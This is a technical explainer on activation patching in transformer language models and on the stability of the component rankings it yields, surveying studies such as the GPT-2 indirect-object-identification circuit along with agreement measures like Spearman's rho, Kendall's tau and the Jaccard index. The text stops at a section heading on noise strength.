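# Stability of component importance rankings from activation patching in language models

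## How activation patching produces a ranking of components

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts, or components, of a neural network matter for a particular output. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies one component's internal activity from the first run into the second, and records how much the output changes. Repeating this for every component of a language model gives each one a score, and sorting the scores ranks the components. The technique is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention or resample ablation. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to identify the algorithms trained networks carry out. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call it and its offshoots the field's de facto standard for ranking components.

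Researchers use a ranking to decide where to look in a network too large to inspect part by part. Activation patching leaves them many details to choose. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared several published variants and found that they could pick out different components for the same behaviour in the same model. The conclusions a ranking can support therefore depend on how the researcher produced it.

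### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the computation in terms of a residual stream, a running vector at each token position that starts as the token's own vector. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logits determine the probabilities of the next token, with higher logits giving higher probabilities.

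Each layer contains several attention heads and one MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, reads from the stream where the weight is high, and writes a transformed copy into the stream at its own position. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and their outputs add up. The MLP block processes each position separately, passing its vector through a wide row of neurons and adding the result to the stream. GPT-2 small, released by OpenAI in 2019 and still the usual test model in this literature, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

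Because component outputs add up, a researcher can replace one head's contribution without changing anything else in that layer. But later layers all read from the same residual stream, so the replacement changes their inputs. A patching score therefore combines a component's direct effect on the logits with every effect that passes through later components.

### From two prompts to a ranked list

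The most common example in patching work is indirect object identification (IOI), which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studied in GPT-2 small. One sentence from the paper is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject, whose name already appears twice. The procedure below uses this sentence as the clean prompt.

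1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the output of every component at every position.
2. Run the model on a corrupted prompt, a matched sentence with a different answer. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" is enough: the right continuation is now "John".
3. Run the model on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the output of a single component, say L9H9, with the output saved in step 1. All later layers compute as usual from the altered stream.
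4. Read the output metric, a single number, from each of the three runs.
5. Go back to step 3 with the next component, until every component has a score.
6. Repeat with more pairs of prompts, average each component's scores and sort the components by their averages.

Copying clean activity into the corrupted run, as here, is denoising; the reverse, noising, does not always give the same order.

The two prompts need to be similar because a component's activity reflects many things at once, and its score measures its part in the difference between the prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that process the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence would find components that represent the language, and might not affect recall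 of the fact. In the IOI pair above, both sentences contain the same two names in the same grammatical frame. A head that only signals that a name should come next has much the same output on both, so patching it changes little and it ranks near the bottom, even if the model could not do the task without it.

For IOI the usual output metric is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It has a direct reading in probabilities, since a logit difference of d makes "Mary" e^d times as probable as "John". Writing LD for the logit difference, the raw score of a component is

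raw score = LD(patched) − LD(corrupted)

and the normalised score, often called recovery, is

normalised score = [LD(patched) − LD(corrupted)] / [LD(clean) − LD(corrupted)].

Suppose, with invented figures, that the logit difference on the clean prompt is 3.5, so "Mary" is about 33 times as probable as "John". On the corrupted prompt the difference is −1.0, so "John" is 2.7 times as probable as "Mary". Patching one head's clean output into the corrupted run raises the difference to 1.25. The head's raw score is 1.25 − (−1.0) = 2.25. The gap between the two prompts is 3.5 − (−1.0) = 4.5, so the head recovers 2.25 / 4.5 = 0.5 of it.

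A normalised score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. The score is negative when a component's clean output pushes the model further towards the wrong name. For a single pair of prompts, normalising does not change the order of the components, because all their scores have the same divisor. The scores are not shares of the behaviour that sum to 1, because the clean output of a late head already contains the results of the earlier heads it read from. An early head and a late head can therefore both recover half of the gap through the same chain of computation.

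One pair of prompts provides little evidence about a behaviour in general, so studies average over many pairs. Zhang and Nanda used 500 prompts for IOI, which means 72,000 patched runs for 144 heads. This approach is manageable for the heads of a small model but much less so for the neurons of a large one, so researchers often use gradient-based estimates for the latter. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026), a study of verb conjugation in 29 languages, used 50 prompts for each pair of verb forms. To calculate the normalised score, the study averaged the logit differences over the prompts before dividing.

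Researchers usually display the averages as a heatmap, with layers along one side and heads along the other, and then choose a cutoff for which heads to keep. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. Gidi and colleagues sorted by absolute value, so that a strongly negative head ranks as high as a strongly positive one, and kept the top 20.

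### The circuit behind the IOI task

Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, filled with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. The task can be solved by finding the names in the sentence, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Their published circuit does something close to this with 26 heads in seven groups.

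| Group | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | L2H2, L4H11 | At "went", copy information about the preceding word, "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and write that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and produce a similar signal with the help of the previous-token heads |
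| S-inhibition heads | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers' attention away from that name |
| Name movers | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | L10H7, L11H10 | Attend like name movers, but lower the logit of the name |
| Backup name movers | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Contribute little by default, and more once a researcher disables the name movers |

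Wang and colleagues were surprised that knocking out all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads made up for the loss. They then selected the eight strongest heads that belonged to no other group and had an effect above 2%, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave much like the regular name movers.

Wang and colleagues used plain activation patching in a supporting role, to find out what the S-inhibition heads pass on. They patched in these heads' outputs from altered sentences, some with different names in the same positions and some with the positions of the two names swapped. Reversing the position information changed the logit difference more than twice as much as reversing the name information. For the search, they mainly used path patching, a more selective variant in which a head's patched output reaches only one chosen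 destination, such as the logits or the queries of the name movers (the vectors that determine where those heads attend). They started from the logits and worked backwards, group by group.

Ranking heads by their patching effect does not reproduce the published circuit. Zhang and Nanda applied ordinary patching to each of the 144 heads. Every head they detected belonged to the circuit, but with logit difference as the metric, they found only one of the three name movers.

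Later studies often treat the 26 heads as the correct answer when checking a ranking. This is partly justified, because the circuit retains 87% of the model's logit difference when all other heads are set to their average activity on sentences with three unrelated names. But when Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the full model differently, they found some for which the two results differed by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the model's entire logit difference. The 26 heads therefore omit parts of the mechanism. The analysis also leaves out the MLP blocks, although knocking out every MLP block after the first makes GPT-2 small fail the task.

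Two other tasks appear nearly as often. One is the greater-than task from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023), in which the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The metric is the total probability of the two-digit years above 32 minus that of all the others. The corrupted prompt changes the start year to one that ends in 01. The circuit consists of the MLP blocks of layers 8 to 11 and a few attention heads in layers 5 to 9 that carry the start year to the end of the sentence.

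In subject-verb agreement, the model has to choose the verb form that matches the number of the subject. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the next word should be "does", not "do", even though the nearest noun, "managers", is plural. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) adapts such sentences from *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021). Its corrupted prompts differ from the clean ones only in whether the subject is singular or plural.

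### Where the method came from

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, took the idea from causal statistics, where mediation analysis separates direct from indirect effects. For example, a drug may act on a patient directly, and also indirectly by causing headaches for which the patient takes aspirin. Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2, treating neurons and attention heads as the intermediate step. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gives "she" a much higher probability than "he", and replacing "nurse" with "man" reverses this. They measured a neuron's indirect effect by keeping the original sentence, setting only that neuron to the value it would have had with "man", and recording how the probabilities changed. For attention heads, they used sentences that differ in a single pronoun. They selected heads one at a time,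 either by individual score or by how much each added to those already chosen, and found that 10 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small matched the effect of intervening on all of them.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) applied the three runs to factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL and named the procedure causal tracing. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added random noise to the subject's token vectors, then restored the clean activity at one layer and one position at a time and measured the probability of "Seattle". Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs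 only 1.6, so Meng and colleagues hypothesized that MLP blocks in the middle layers store facts.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated much of the search for circuits. Its algorithm, ACDC, works backwards from the output through the edges between components. It feeds corrupted activations through each edge in turn and deletes the edge if the model's output distribution shifts by less than a preset threshold. On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, all of which earlier manual work had already found.

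### What researchers use rankings for

The most direct use of a ranking is to extract a circuit by keeping the components that score above a threshold. Marks and colleagues did this for grammatical agreement in Pythia-70M, a small open model, using gradient-estimated scores for features. Features are directions in the model's activity that an auxiliary network picks out as interpretable. For one sentence type, they set the threshold high so that a person could label everything that remained, so the cut-off reflects the limits of manual labeling as much as any boundary inside the model. The resulting circuit had 86 items and accounted for about a fifth of the model's performance on the task.

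A ranking can also suggest where to intervene. After tracing facts to the middle MLP blocks, Meng and colleagues rewrote the weights of one such block to change individual facts, a technique they named ROME. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeats the tracing on Google's Gemma-2-2B and edits layers 3 to 10 based on the results. It is much less certain that a high score marks a good place to edit. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) cites earlier evidence that edits do not necessarily work best in the places patching identifies, and *Behemoth* (2026) studies the same question with synthetic facts.

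Steering works in a similar way, except that the researcher changes activity during a run and leaves the weights unchanged. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), a researcher injects a concept at one position in the prompt, and the model has to report which position it was. A sweep over all heads gave scores near zero for most and large scores for a few, which the study calls router heads. The researcher then forces those heads to attend to a different position, to test whether the model reports that position instead.

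Researchers also use rankings as evidence for claims about how a behaviour works. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) attributes the success of persuasive but wrong arguments to a few "decision heads". In the Llama model it tests, patching the top head, L17H24, recovers 67% of the probability that the right answer had lost. In the Qwen model, two heads recover 35.6% and 35.1%, each with an uncertainty of more than ±10 points, and they swap first and second place between experiments. These results are consistent with both heads mattering, but they don't establish which matters more. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) studies agreement in Pythia-1B and attributes the transport of the subject's grammatical number to a single head, L13H7. Gidi and colleagues treat the whole heatmap as a signature. They correlate the heatmaps of different languages and conclude from the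 similarity that multilingual models partly reuse the same machinery for agreement.

### The choices that make up a configuration

None of these studies could start patching before settling a number of details, and few settle them only once. Conmy and colleagues describe the usual workflow as a loop in which researchers choose a behaviour, a dataset and a metric, decide how finely to divide the model, patch, and then start again with a slightly different dataset or division until the explanation satisfies them. A published ranking may thus be the last of several. One full set of choices is a configuration, and it consists of

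- the components to rank, such as heads, MLP blocks, neurons or edges, and whether to patch them at every token position or only at some;
- the corruption, for instance random noise on the subject, a swapped name, three unrelated names or a start year ending in 01;
- the output metric, such as a logit difference, the probability of the right answer or a distance between whole output distributions;
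- the direction of patching, from clean to corrupted or from corrupted to clean;
- the estimator, either exact patching or an approximation from gradients;
- the averaging, including whether to normalise before or after taking the mean and whether to sort by signed or absolute score;
- the prompts, meaning their templates, their number and any filter on them, such as the rule of Gidi and colleagues to keep only prompts that the model completes correctly.

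## What it means for a ranking to be stable

A ranking is stable if it stays much the same when a researcher changes something that should not matter. Suppose one group patches the 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 500 IOI sentences, and another group uses 500 different sentences from the same templates. Both want to know which heads carry out the task, so their rankings ought to agree.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, describe the problem in statistical terms. A component's effect differs from prompt to prompt, and the quantity of interest is its expected effect over all the prompt pairs that represent the behaviour:

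μ_e = E[S(e, x, x_corr)]

Here S is the score of component e for a clean prompt x and a corrupted prompt x_corr. A study's average of S over a few hundred pairs is an estimate of μ_e, so a published ranking is a sorted list of estimates, each with its own error. Few papers report these errors.

### Sampling variance, robustness and generality

Sampling variance is how much a ranking changes when it is computed on new prompts from the same source. It shrinks as the number of prompts grows. Researchers can estimate it without new data by bootstrapping, which means drawing prompts at random, with replacement, from the existing set and ranking the components again. Méloux and colleagues did this 100 times for each task and often got noticeably different circuits.

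Whether prompts come from the same source depends partly on how the task is defined. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) separates resampling variance, which comes from new prompts of the same kind, from rephrasing variance, which comes from new wording for the same task. If IOI is defined by its 15 templates, a sixteenth template is a different population, but if IOI means any sentence with an indirect object, the new template is another sample from the same population.

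Robustness is agreement between the rankings produced by methods that a competent researcher could equally well have chosen, such as taking the mean or the median over prompts. More prompts don't help when two methods have different expected scores, because the extra data only brings each ranking closer to the one implied by its own method's expected scores. Deciding which methods are defensible also takes judgement. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, includes only settings that already appear in a published implementation.

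Generality is agreement between rankings across tasks. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) ranks the more than 79,000 edges of Gemma-2-2B separately for different subtasks of adding two numbers, and treats two subtasks as equivalent if the correlation between their rankings reaches a chosen threshold. The less the rankings agreed, the more the model's performance varied between subtasks. Low agreement across tasks can therefore be a finding about the model, unlike low agreement between two samples of the same prompts, which means that the ranking needs more data.

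### Measures of agreement

Spearman's rho compares the positions of components in two complete rankings. For n components without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

where d is the difference between a component's two ranks. Suppose one set of prompts puts five heads in the order A, B, C, D, E and another puts them in the order B, A, C, E, D. Four heads have moved by one place, so Σd² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

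Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Five heads form 10 pairs. The two lists put eight of these in the same order and two (A and B, D and E) in opposite orders, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, here 80%. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) compares exact patching with a gradient-based estimate and finds τ from 0.35 to 0.72 depending on the model and task, so the two methods order between 68% and 86% of pairs the same way.

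Rho and tau count a swap near the bottom of the list as much as one near the top. Pearson's correlation uses the scores rather than the ranks. It measures how closely the points fall on a straight line when one set of scores is plotted against the other, so the components with the largest scores have the most influence.

Many studies use only the top of a ranking, so comparing sets is more natural. Top-k overlap is the share of the first k components that two lists have in common. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared components by the number that appear in either list. In the example, the top four heads are A, B, C and D in one list and A, B, C and E in the other, which gives an overlap of 75% and a Jaccard index of 3/5 = 0.6. Both measures are 100% for the top three and zero for the top one. The cut-off can matter just as much in practice. In the Qwen model from *How LLMs Are Persuaded*,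 the two strongest heads swap ranks between experiments, so the overlap is 100% for the top two and zero for the top one.

If two top-20 lists share 19 heads, their overlap is 95% and their Jaccard index is 19/21, or about 0.90. The two measures differ more when the lists share 10 heads, which gives an overlap of 50% and a Jaccard index of 10/30, or about 0.33. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a mean Jaccard index of 0.8 under bootstrapping as the minimum for reporting a circuit as stable. Two circuits of equal size with a Jaccard index of 0.8 share about 89% of their edges.

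But circuits often differ in size, which alone lowers the Jaccard index. A 50-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 100-edge one scores 0.5. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) therefore also reports containment, the share of the smaller circuit that lies in the larger. Across random seeds, its IOI circuits have a median Jaccard index of 0.53 but a median containment of 0.93, so they are mostly nested.

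Any overlap also needs to be compared with chance. Two random lists of k components out of N share k²/N on average. For top-20 lists, this is about 2.8 heads in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, but only 0.4 in a model with 1,024. Five shared heads would therefore be weak evidence of agreement in GPT-2 small and much stronger evidence in the larger model. For circuits of k edges out of |E|, Mahale gives the Jaccard index expected by chance as roughly k/(2|E| − k), which is 0.0031 for 200 of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. The average Jaccard index between Mahale's circuits was 0.14, about 45 times as high, but half of all pairs had an index of 0.04 or less. With so many edges, two circuits can overlap far more than expected by chance and still share only a small fraction of their edges.

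The coefficient of variation (CV) measures the spread of a single component's scores as the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean. If a head scores 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6 on four prompts, the mean is 0.4, the standard deviation is 0.2 and the CV is 0.5. Méloux and colleagues found values near 0.5 for exact edge scores in GPT-2 small. A CV of 0.5 can still allow a precise estimate of the mean, because averaging over n independent prompts divides the error by √n. With 100 prompts, the head's mean of 0.4 has a standard error of 0.02, which is enough to distinguish it from a head at 0.2 but not from one at 0.39. The CV is not very useful for unimportant components, because dividing by a mean close to zero makes even tiny fluctuations look huge.

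### Why the measures can disagree

Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) ran a check on Llama-3.1-70B in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* that shows how much these measures can differ. The model sees words arranged in a pattern such as AAABAAA and has to supply the next one, here B. They took each head's average output on clean prompts, patched it into prompts with a scrambled pattern and recorded the gain in the probability of the right word. They did this for all 5,120 heads, once by exact patching and once by attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of all heads together. Both runs used the same prompts, so any disagreement comes from the estimate.

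The Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.983, which suggests that the methods are practically equivalent. Spearman's rho was only 0.60. The overlap at the top was high at every cut-off they tried:

| Cut-off | Overlap | Jaccard index (calculated from the overlap) | Heads shared by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 95% | 0.90 | 0.1 |
| Top 50 | 90% | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| Top 150 | 91% | about 0.83 | 4.4 |

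Pinier and colleagues conclude that attribution patching is good enough for selecting the strongest heads, but that the complete rankings "are not interchangeable". They add that a check on one model does not establish the same accuracy for the other 16 they study.

The gap probably arises because most components have almost no effect. Two heads with true effects of 0.0001 and 0.0002 can easily swap ranks if the estimates are off by 0.0005, and thousands of such swaps lower rho without changing the top 20. Other language models show the same lopsided distribution. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), the middle half of all gradient-based scores lies within 0.0003 of zero when denoising, while the largest reach about 1.2. *DifFRACT* (2026) similarly explains a gap between Pearson and Spearman correlations in a diffusion model by noting that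 scores agree well for strong connections, while noise determines the order of connections with similar predicted scores.

But the order below the top 150 heads is probably not all noise. If two long rankings agree exactly except within one block of neighbouring ranks, where the order is random, then rho is about 1 − q³, where q is the block's share of the list. If all the heads after the first 150 were in random order, q would be 0.97 and rho only about 0.09. A rho of 0.60 corresponds to a random block of about 74% of the heads. Real rankings do not split cleanly into exact and random parts, but the two methods must still agree to some extent well down the list.

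Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast between sets and ranks in *HydraHead*. They ranked the 448 heads of Qwen3-1.7B by their effect on finding a piece of information in a long text, so that they could keep ordinary attention for the important heads and use a kind that needs less computation elsewhere. By their thresholds, 29 heads were critical and 407 were safe to replace. When they varied the length of the text, the set of the top 32 heads changed little, although the exact ranks drifted at intermediate lengths. They note that individual ranks are noisy even when the selected set is robust, and they rely only on the set.

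Tan and colleagues attribute the noise to compensation by backup heads like those in the IOI circuit, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Their main scoring step holds the outputs of later attention heads fixed, which should prevent most such compensation. Also, a backup head that always responded the same way would shift a score without making it noisy.

A high Pearson correlation does not always mean that the top of a ranking is stable, because one component with a very large score on both measures can produce a sizeable correlation even if the measures are unrelated across the other components. *reward-lens* (2026) compares patching effects with each component's direct contribution to the output of reward models, which score the answers of other models. In one case with 64 components, Pearson's correlation was 0.42 and Spearman's was only 0.125, a difference the paper attributes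 to single extreme components.

### Stability, faithfulness and identifiability

A stable ranking can still be wrong. Sorting the heads of GPT-2 small by position, from L0H0 to L11H11, gives the same order every time but no information about any task. Real methods can also produce the same error repeatedly. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, exact patching ranks L4H11 seventh for IOI, but attribution patching underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks it 27th. Much of this error comes from the approximation, so attribution patching would probably rank the head too low on new prompts as well.

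Faithfulness is a separate test that measures how much of the full model's behaviour a circuit reproduces when a researcher patches or removes everything outside it. The 26 IOI heads, for example, retain 87% of the logit difference. This score depends only on which components are in the circuit, so reordering them doesn't change it. Wu and colleagues tested a new edge-scoring method for both stability and faithfulness. The sets of edges it selected were at least as consistent as those from an established gradient-based method, and often more so. The researchers then checked that the circuits were about equally faithful, since a method could also gain stability by picking the same irrelevant edges every time.

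Pinier and colleagues tested their ranking more directly by switching off heads in order, starting with the highest ranked. With 125 of the 5,120 heads off, accuracy fell from 71.5% to below 25%, the level expected from guessing among four options. When they switched off randomly chosen heads instead, accuracy in the typical run stayed above 25% even with far more heads off. This is evidence that the top of the ranking identifies heads that accuracy depends on, but it does not show whether the fifth head matters more than the sixth.

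A circuit is identifiable if, given unlimited prompts, the evidence would fit only that circuit. Méloux and colleagues point out that unstable results could mean that several circuits fit the evidence equally well, but finite samples and approximation errors also cause instability. Stable results do not prove that only one circuit fits, because a method may return the same one of several each time.

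All of this concerns a single trained model, and even a perfectly stable patching ranking may not carry over to a retrained copy. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained the same architectures repeatedly from different random seeds and compared where the heads attend. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity of best-matching heads fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5.

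### When a ranking should change

Some changes to a patching experiment alter what it measures, so there is no reason to expect the same ranking. Changing the corrupted prompt often does this. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" in an IOI sentence leaves one repeated name in both prompts, so patching finds heads that respond to which name is repeated. If the corrupted sentence has three different names instead, patching also tests for heads that respond to whether any name is repeated.

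Vaidyanathan and colleagues used corrupted sentences with three different names, so the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads had no repeated name to detect. A denoising ranking put eight of these nine heads outside the top 26. Their low positions correctly reflect how much each head's clean output restores by itself in a sentence without a repeated name. They would be misleading only if used to judge whether GPT-2 small uses those heads on ordinary IOI sentences.

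The strength of a corruption can also affect which components appear important. When Méloux and colleagues added random noise to the token vectors of GPT-2 small, varying its amplitude from 0.01 to 5 changed the circuits they found. They note that the amplitude determines whether the experiment tests which components pass on small disturbances or large ones. The change in circuits counts against a claim that a circuit handles disturbances of any reasonable size, but the circuits found at high amplitudes are irrelevant to a claim about small disturbances only.

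## Corruption, output metric and averaging

Two researchers can study the same task in the same model with the same clean prompts and still rank the components differently. They may replace a component's activity in different ways, use different output metrics or average over the prompts differently.

### Replacing a component's activity

A replacement can come from a corrupted prompt, as in the IOI example, or the researcher can set it directly without a second prompt, which is usually called ablation.

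| Method | Where the replacement comes from | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | A run in which random numbers disturb the vectors of key tokens | How far clean activity repairs a run with scrambled input |
| Token swap | A run on a similar, natural sentence with a different answer | How much the component contributes to the difference between the two sentences |
| Zero ablation | All zeros | The effect of the component writing nothing |
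| Mean ablation | The component's average output over a set of prompts | The effect of losing whatever varies from prompt to prompt |
| Resample ablation | The component's output on a random prompt from the same task | The effect of supplying another prompt's information |
| Optimal ablation | The fixed output that does the least damage to the model's predictions | The least damage possible if the component has no information about the prompt |

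The names are not fully settled. Heimersheim and Nanda use "resample ablation" for noising with any corrupted prompt. The table uses the narrower meaning from Li and Janson's *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024).

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, explains the difference between zero and mean ablation by splitting a head's output on prompt x into two parts:

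a(x) = μ + δ(x)

Here μ is the head's average output and δ(x) is its deviation from that average on prompt x. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only δ(x). Suppose a head writes 5.1 in some direction on one prompt and 4.9 on another, so its mean is 5. Mean ablation changes its output by 0.1 each time, and zero ablation changes it by about 5. If the head wrote 2 and −2 instead, its mean would be zero and the two ablations would be identical.

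If a head always outputs 5, later layers may depend on that value for reasons unrelated to the task. Zero ablation can then make the head look important even though it carries no information about the prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled because zero is not a special activation value for the model.

### The first systematic comparison

Zhang and Nanda made the first systematic study of these choices. They used denoising throughout, on models of up to 6 billion parameters and five tasks: factual recall, mainly in GPT-2 XL; IOI and greater-than in GPT-2 small; arithmetic in GPT-J; and Python documentation completion in a four-layer attention-only model. They compared token swaps with Gaussian noise whose standard deviation was three times that of the token embeddings. Their metrics were logit difference, the probability of the right answer, and KL divergence,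 which measures how far one whole output distribution is from another.

For IOI, they corrupted only the second mention of the subject, either with noise or by swapping in the indirect object's name. The table lists the heads they detected.

| Corruption | Metric | Heads with a positive effect | Heads with a negative effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token swap | Logit difference | L5H5, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10, L9H9 | L10H7, L11H10 |
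| Token swap | Probability | L5H5, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10, L9H9 | L10H7 |
| Token swap | KL divergence | L5H5, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10, L9H9 | L10H7, L11H10 |
| Noise | Logit difference | L3H0, L5H5, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10, L9H9 | L10H7, L11H10 |
| Noise | Probability | L3H0, L5H5, L7H9, L8H6 | L0H10, L10H7, L11H10 |
| Noise | KL divergence | L5H5, L7H9, L8H6 | L0H10, L10H7, L11H10 |

Together, the six combinations found nine heads, and four of them (L5H5, L7H9, L8H6 and L10H7) appear in every row. All six missed the other 17 heads of the published circuit, including the name movers L9H6 and L10H0. With logit difference as the metric, only one head was found with one corruption but not the other.

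The two corruption methods disagree much more on the greater-than task. With logit difference as the metric, changing the start year detected five heads and adding noise detected eight, with three in common (a Jaccard index of 0.3). Four of the five heads detected by changing the year also appear in earlier circuit studies, whereas the noise results looked mostly haphazard. On the Python task the lists also varied, but all six combinations detected L3H0 and L3H6 at the last token.

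For factual recall, Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of prompts and patched five neighbouring MLP blocks at a time. When they corrupted the prompts with noise, the effects peaked clearly around layer 16, which fits Meng and colleagues' claim that middle layers store facts. The peak was hardly visible when they swapped tokens instead. Across several window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swaps.

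Noise does not always exaggerate a peak. In arithmetic, token swaps gave up to four times the concentration that noise did for addition and subtraction, and the two corruptions gave nearly the same result for multiplication. Patching several blocks together also raised the peak in factual recall, to 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the blocks' separate effects for windows of 3, 5 and 10 blocks.

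### The case for token swaps

Zhang and Nanda recommend token swaps because noise gives the model inputs unlike those in its training data, which may break the mechanism under study. They looked for signs of this in the IOI name movers. On clean prompts, these heads' attention to the indirect object averaged 0.58. After a token swap, the heads showed the same attention pattern with the two names' roles exchanged, but after noise they split their attention between the names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' clean values recovered the whole logit difference after a swap (a normalised score of 1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49).

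The clearest example of a misleading result is L0H10, a duplicate-token head that helps on clean prompts but received a negative score under noise. It takes the noised vector as direct input, and its usual attention to the first mention of the name largely disappears. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and it comes from a single task. They still regard noise as an option when no swap of matching length is available.

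The heads found with token swaps can also depend on which tokens are changed. Zhang and Nanda repeated the IOI experiment but replaced the first two names with random ones and kept the third, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, John gave a drink to". They now found all three name movers with five of the six combinations, but found no S-inhibition heads with any of them. This makes sense because the S-inhibition heads only direct the name movers' attention, and the sentence no longer contains "Mary" for the name movers to attend to.

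### Logit difference, probability and KL divergence

Probability can't fall below zero, which can hide components that make the right answer less likely. In the IOI runs with token swaps, the right answer started with an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03 on average. Head effects had a mean of 0.003 and a standard deviation of 0.015, and a negative head counted as detected only if it scored below −0.027, two standard deviations below the mean. L11H10 scored −0.022, which missed the cutoff. With noise corruption, the starting probability was 0.13, and the same metric detected L11H10.

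The problem gets worse with stronger corruption. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the starting probability fell to 0.0005. They then found neither negative name mover using probability, but could still find them using logit difference.

Suppose a model has only two possible answers and gives the right one a probability of 0.03. One component lowers the logit difference by 2.33 and another raises it by the same amount. The first reduces the probability to 0.003, a change of 0.027, and the second increases it to 0.24, a change of 0.21. Measured by probability, the second component seems about eight times as important as the first.

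Logit difference also ignores changes that affect both names equally. Zhang and Nanda count this as an advantage, because a head that raises the logits of all names should not be part of the IOI circuit. But if a patch makes "the" more likely than either name, the logit difference can stay the same even though the model no longer gives the right answer.

KL divergence takes the whole vocabulary into account. For a clean output distribution P and another distribution Q, it is

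D(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log[P(t)/Q(t)],

summed over all tokens t. A component's score is the amount by which patching reduces the distance from the clean distribution. Unlike logit difference, this metric registers a change in the probability of "the", and it does not require a particular wrong answer for comparison. It does not reliably reveal negative components, however. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first two names, only logit difference detected the two negative name movers.

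The metric can also change which token position seems most important. For factual recall with noise, the total effect at the subject's last token was 1.74 times the effect at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 0.77 times when measured by logit difference. With token swaps, the ratios were 4.33 and 1.22, so the last token had the larger effect by either metric.

### Noise strength

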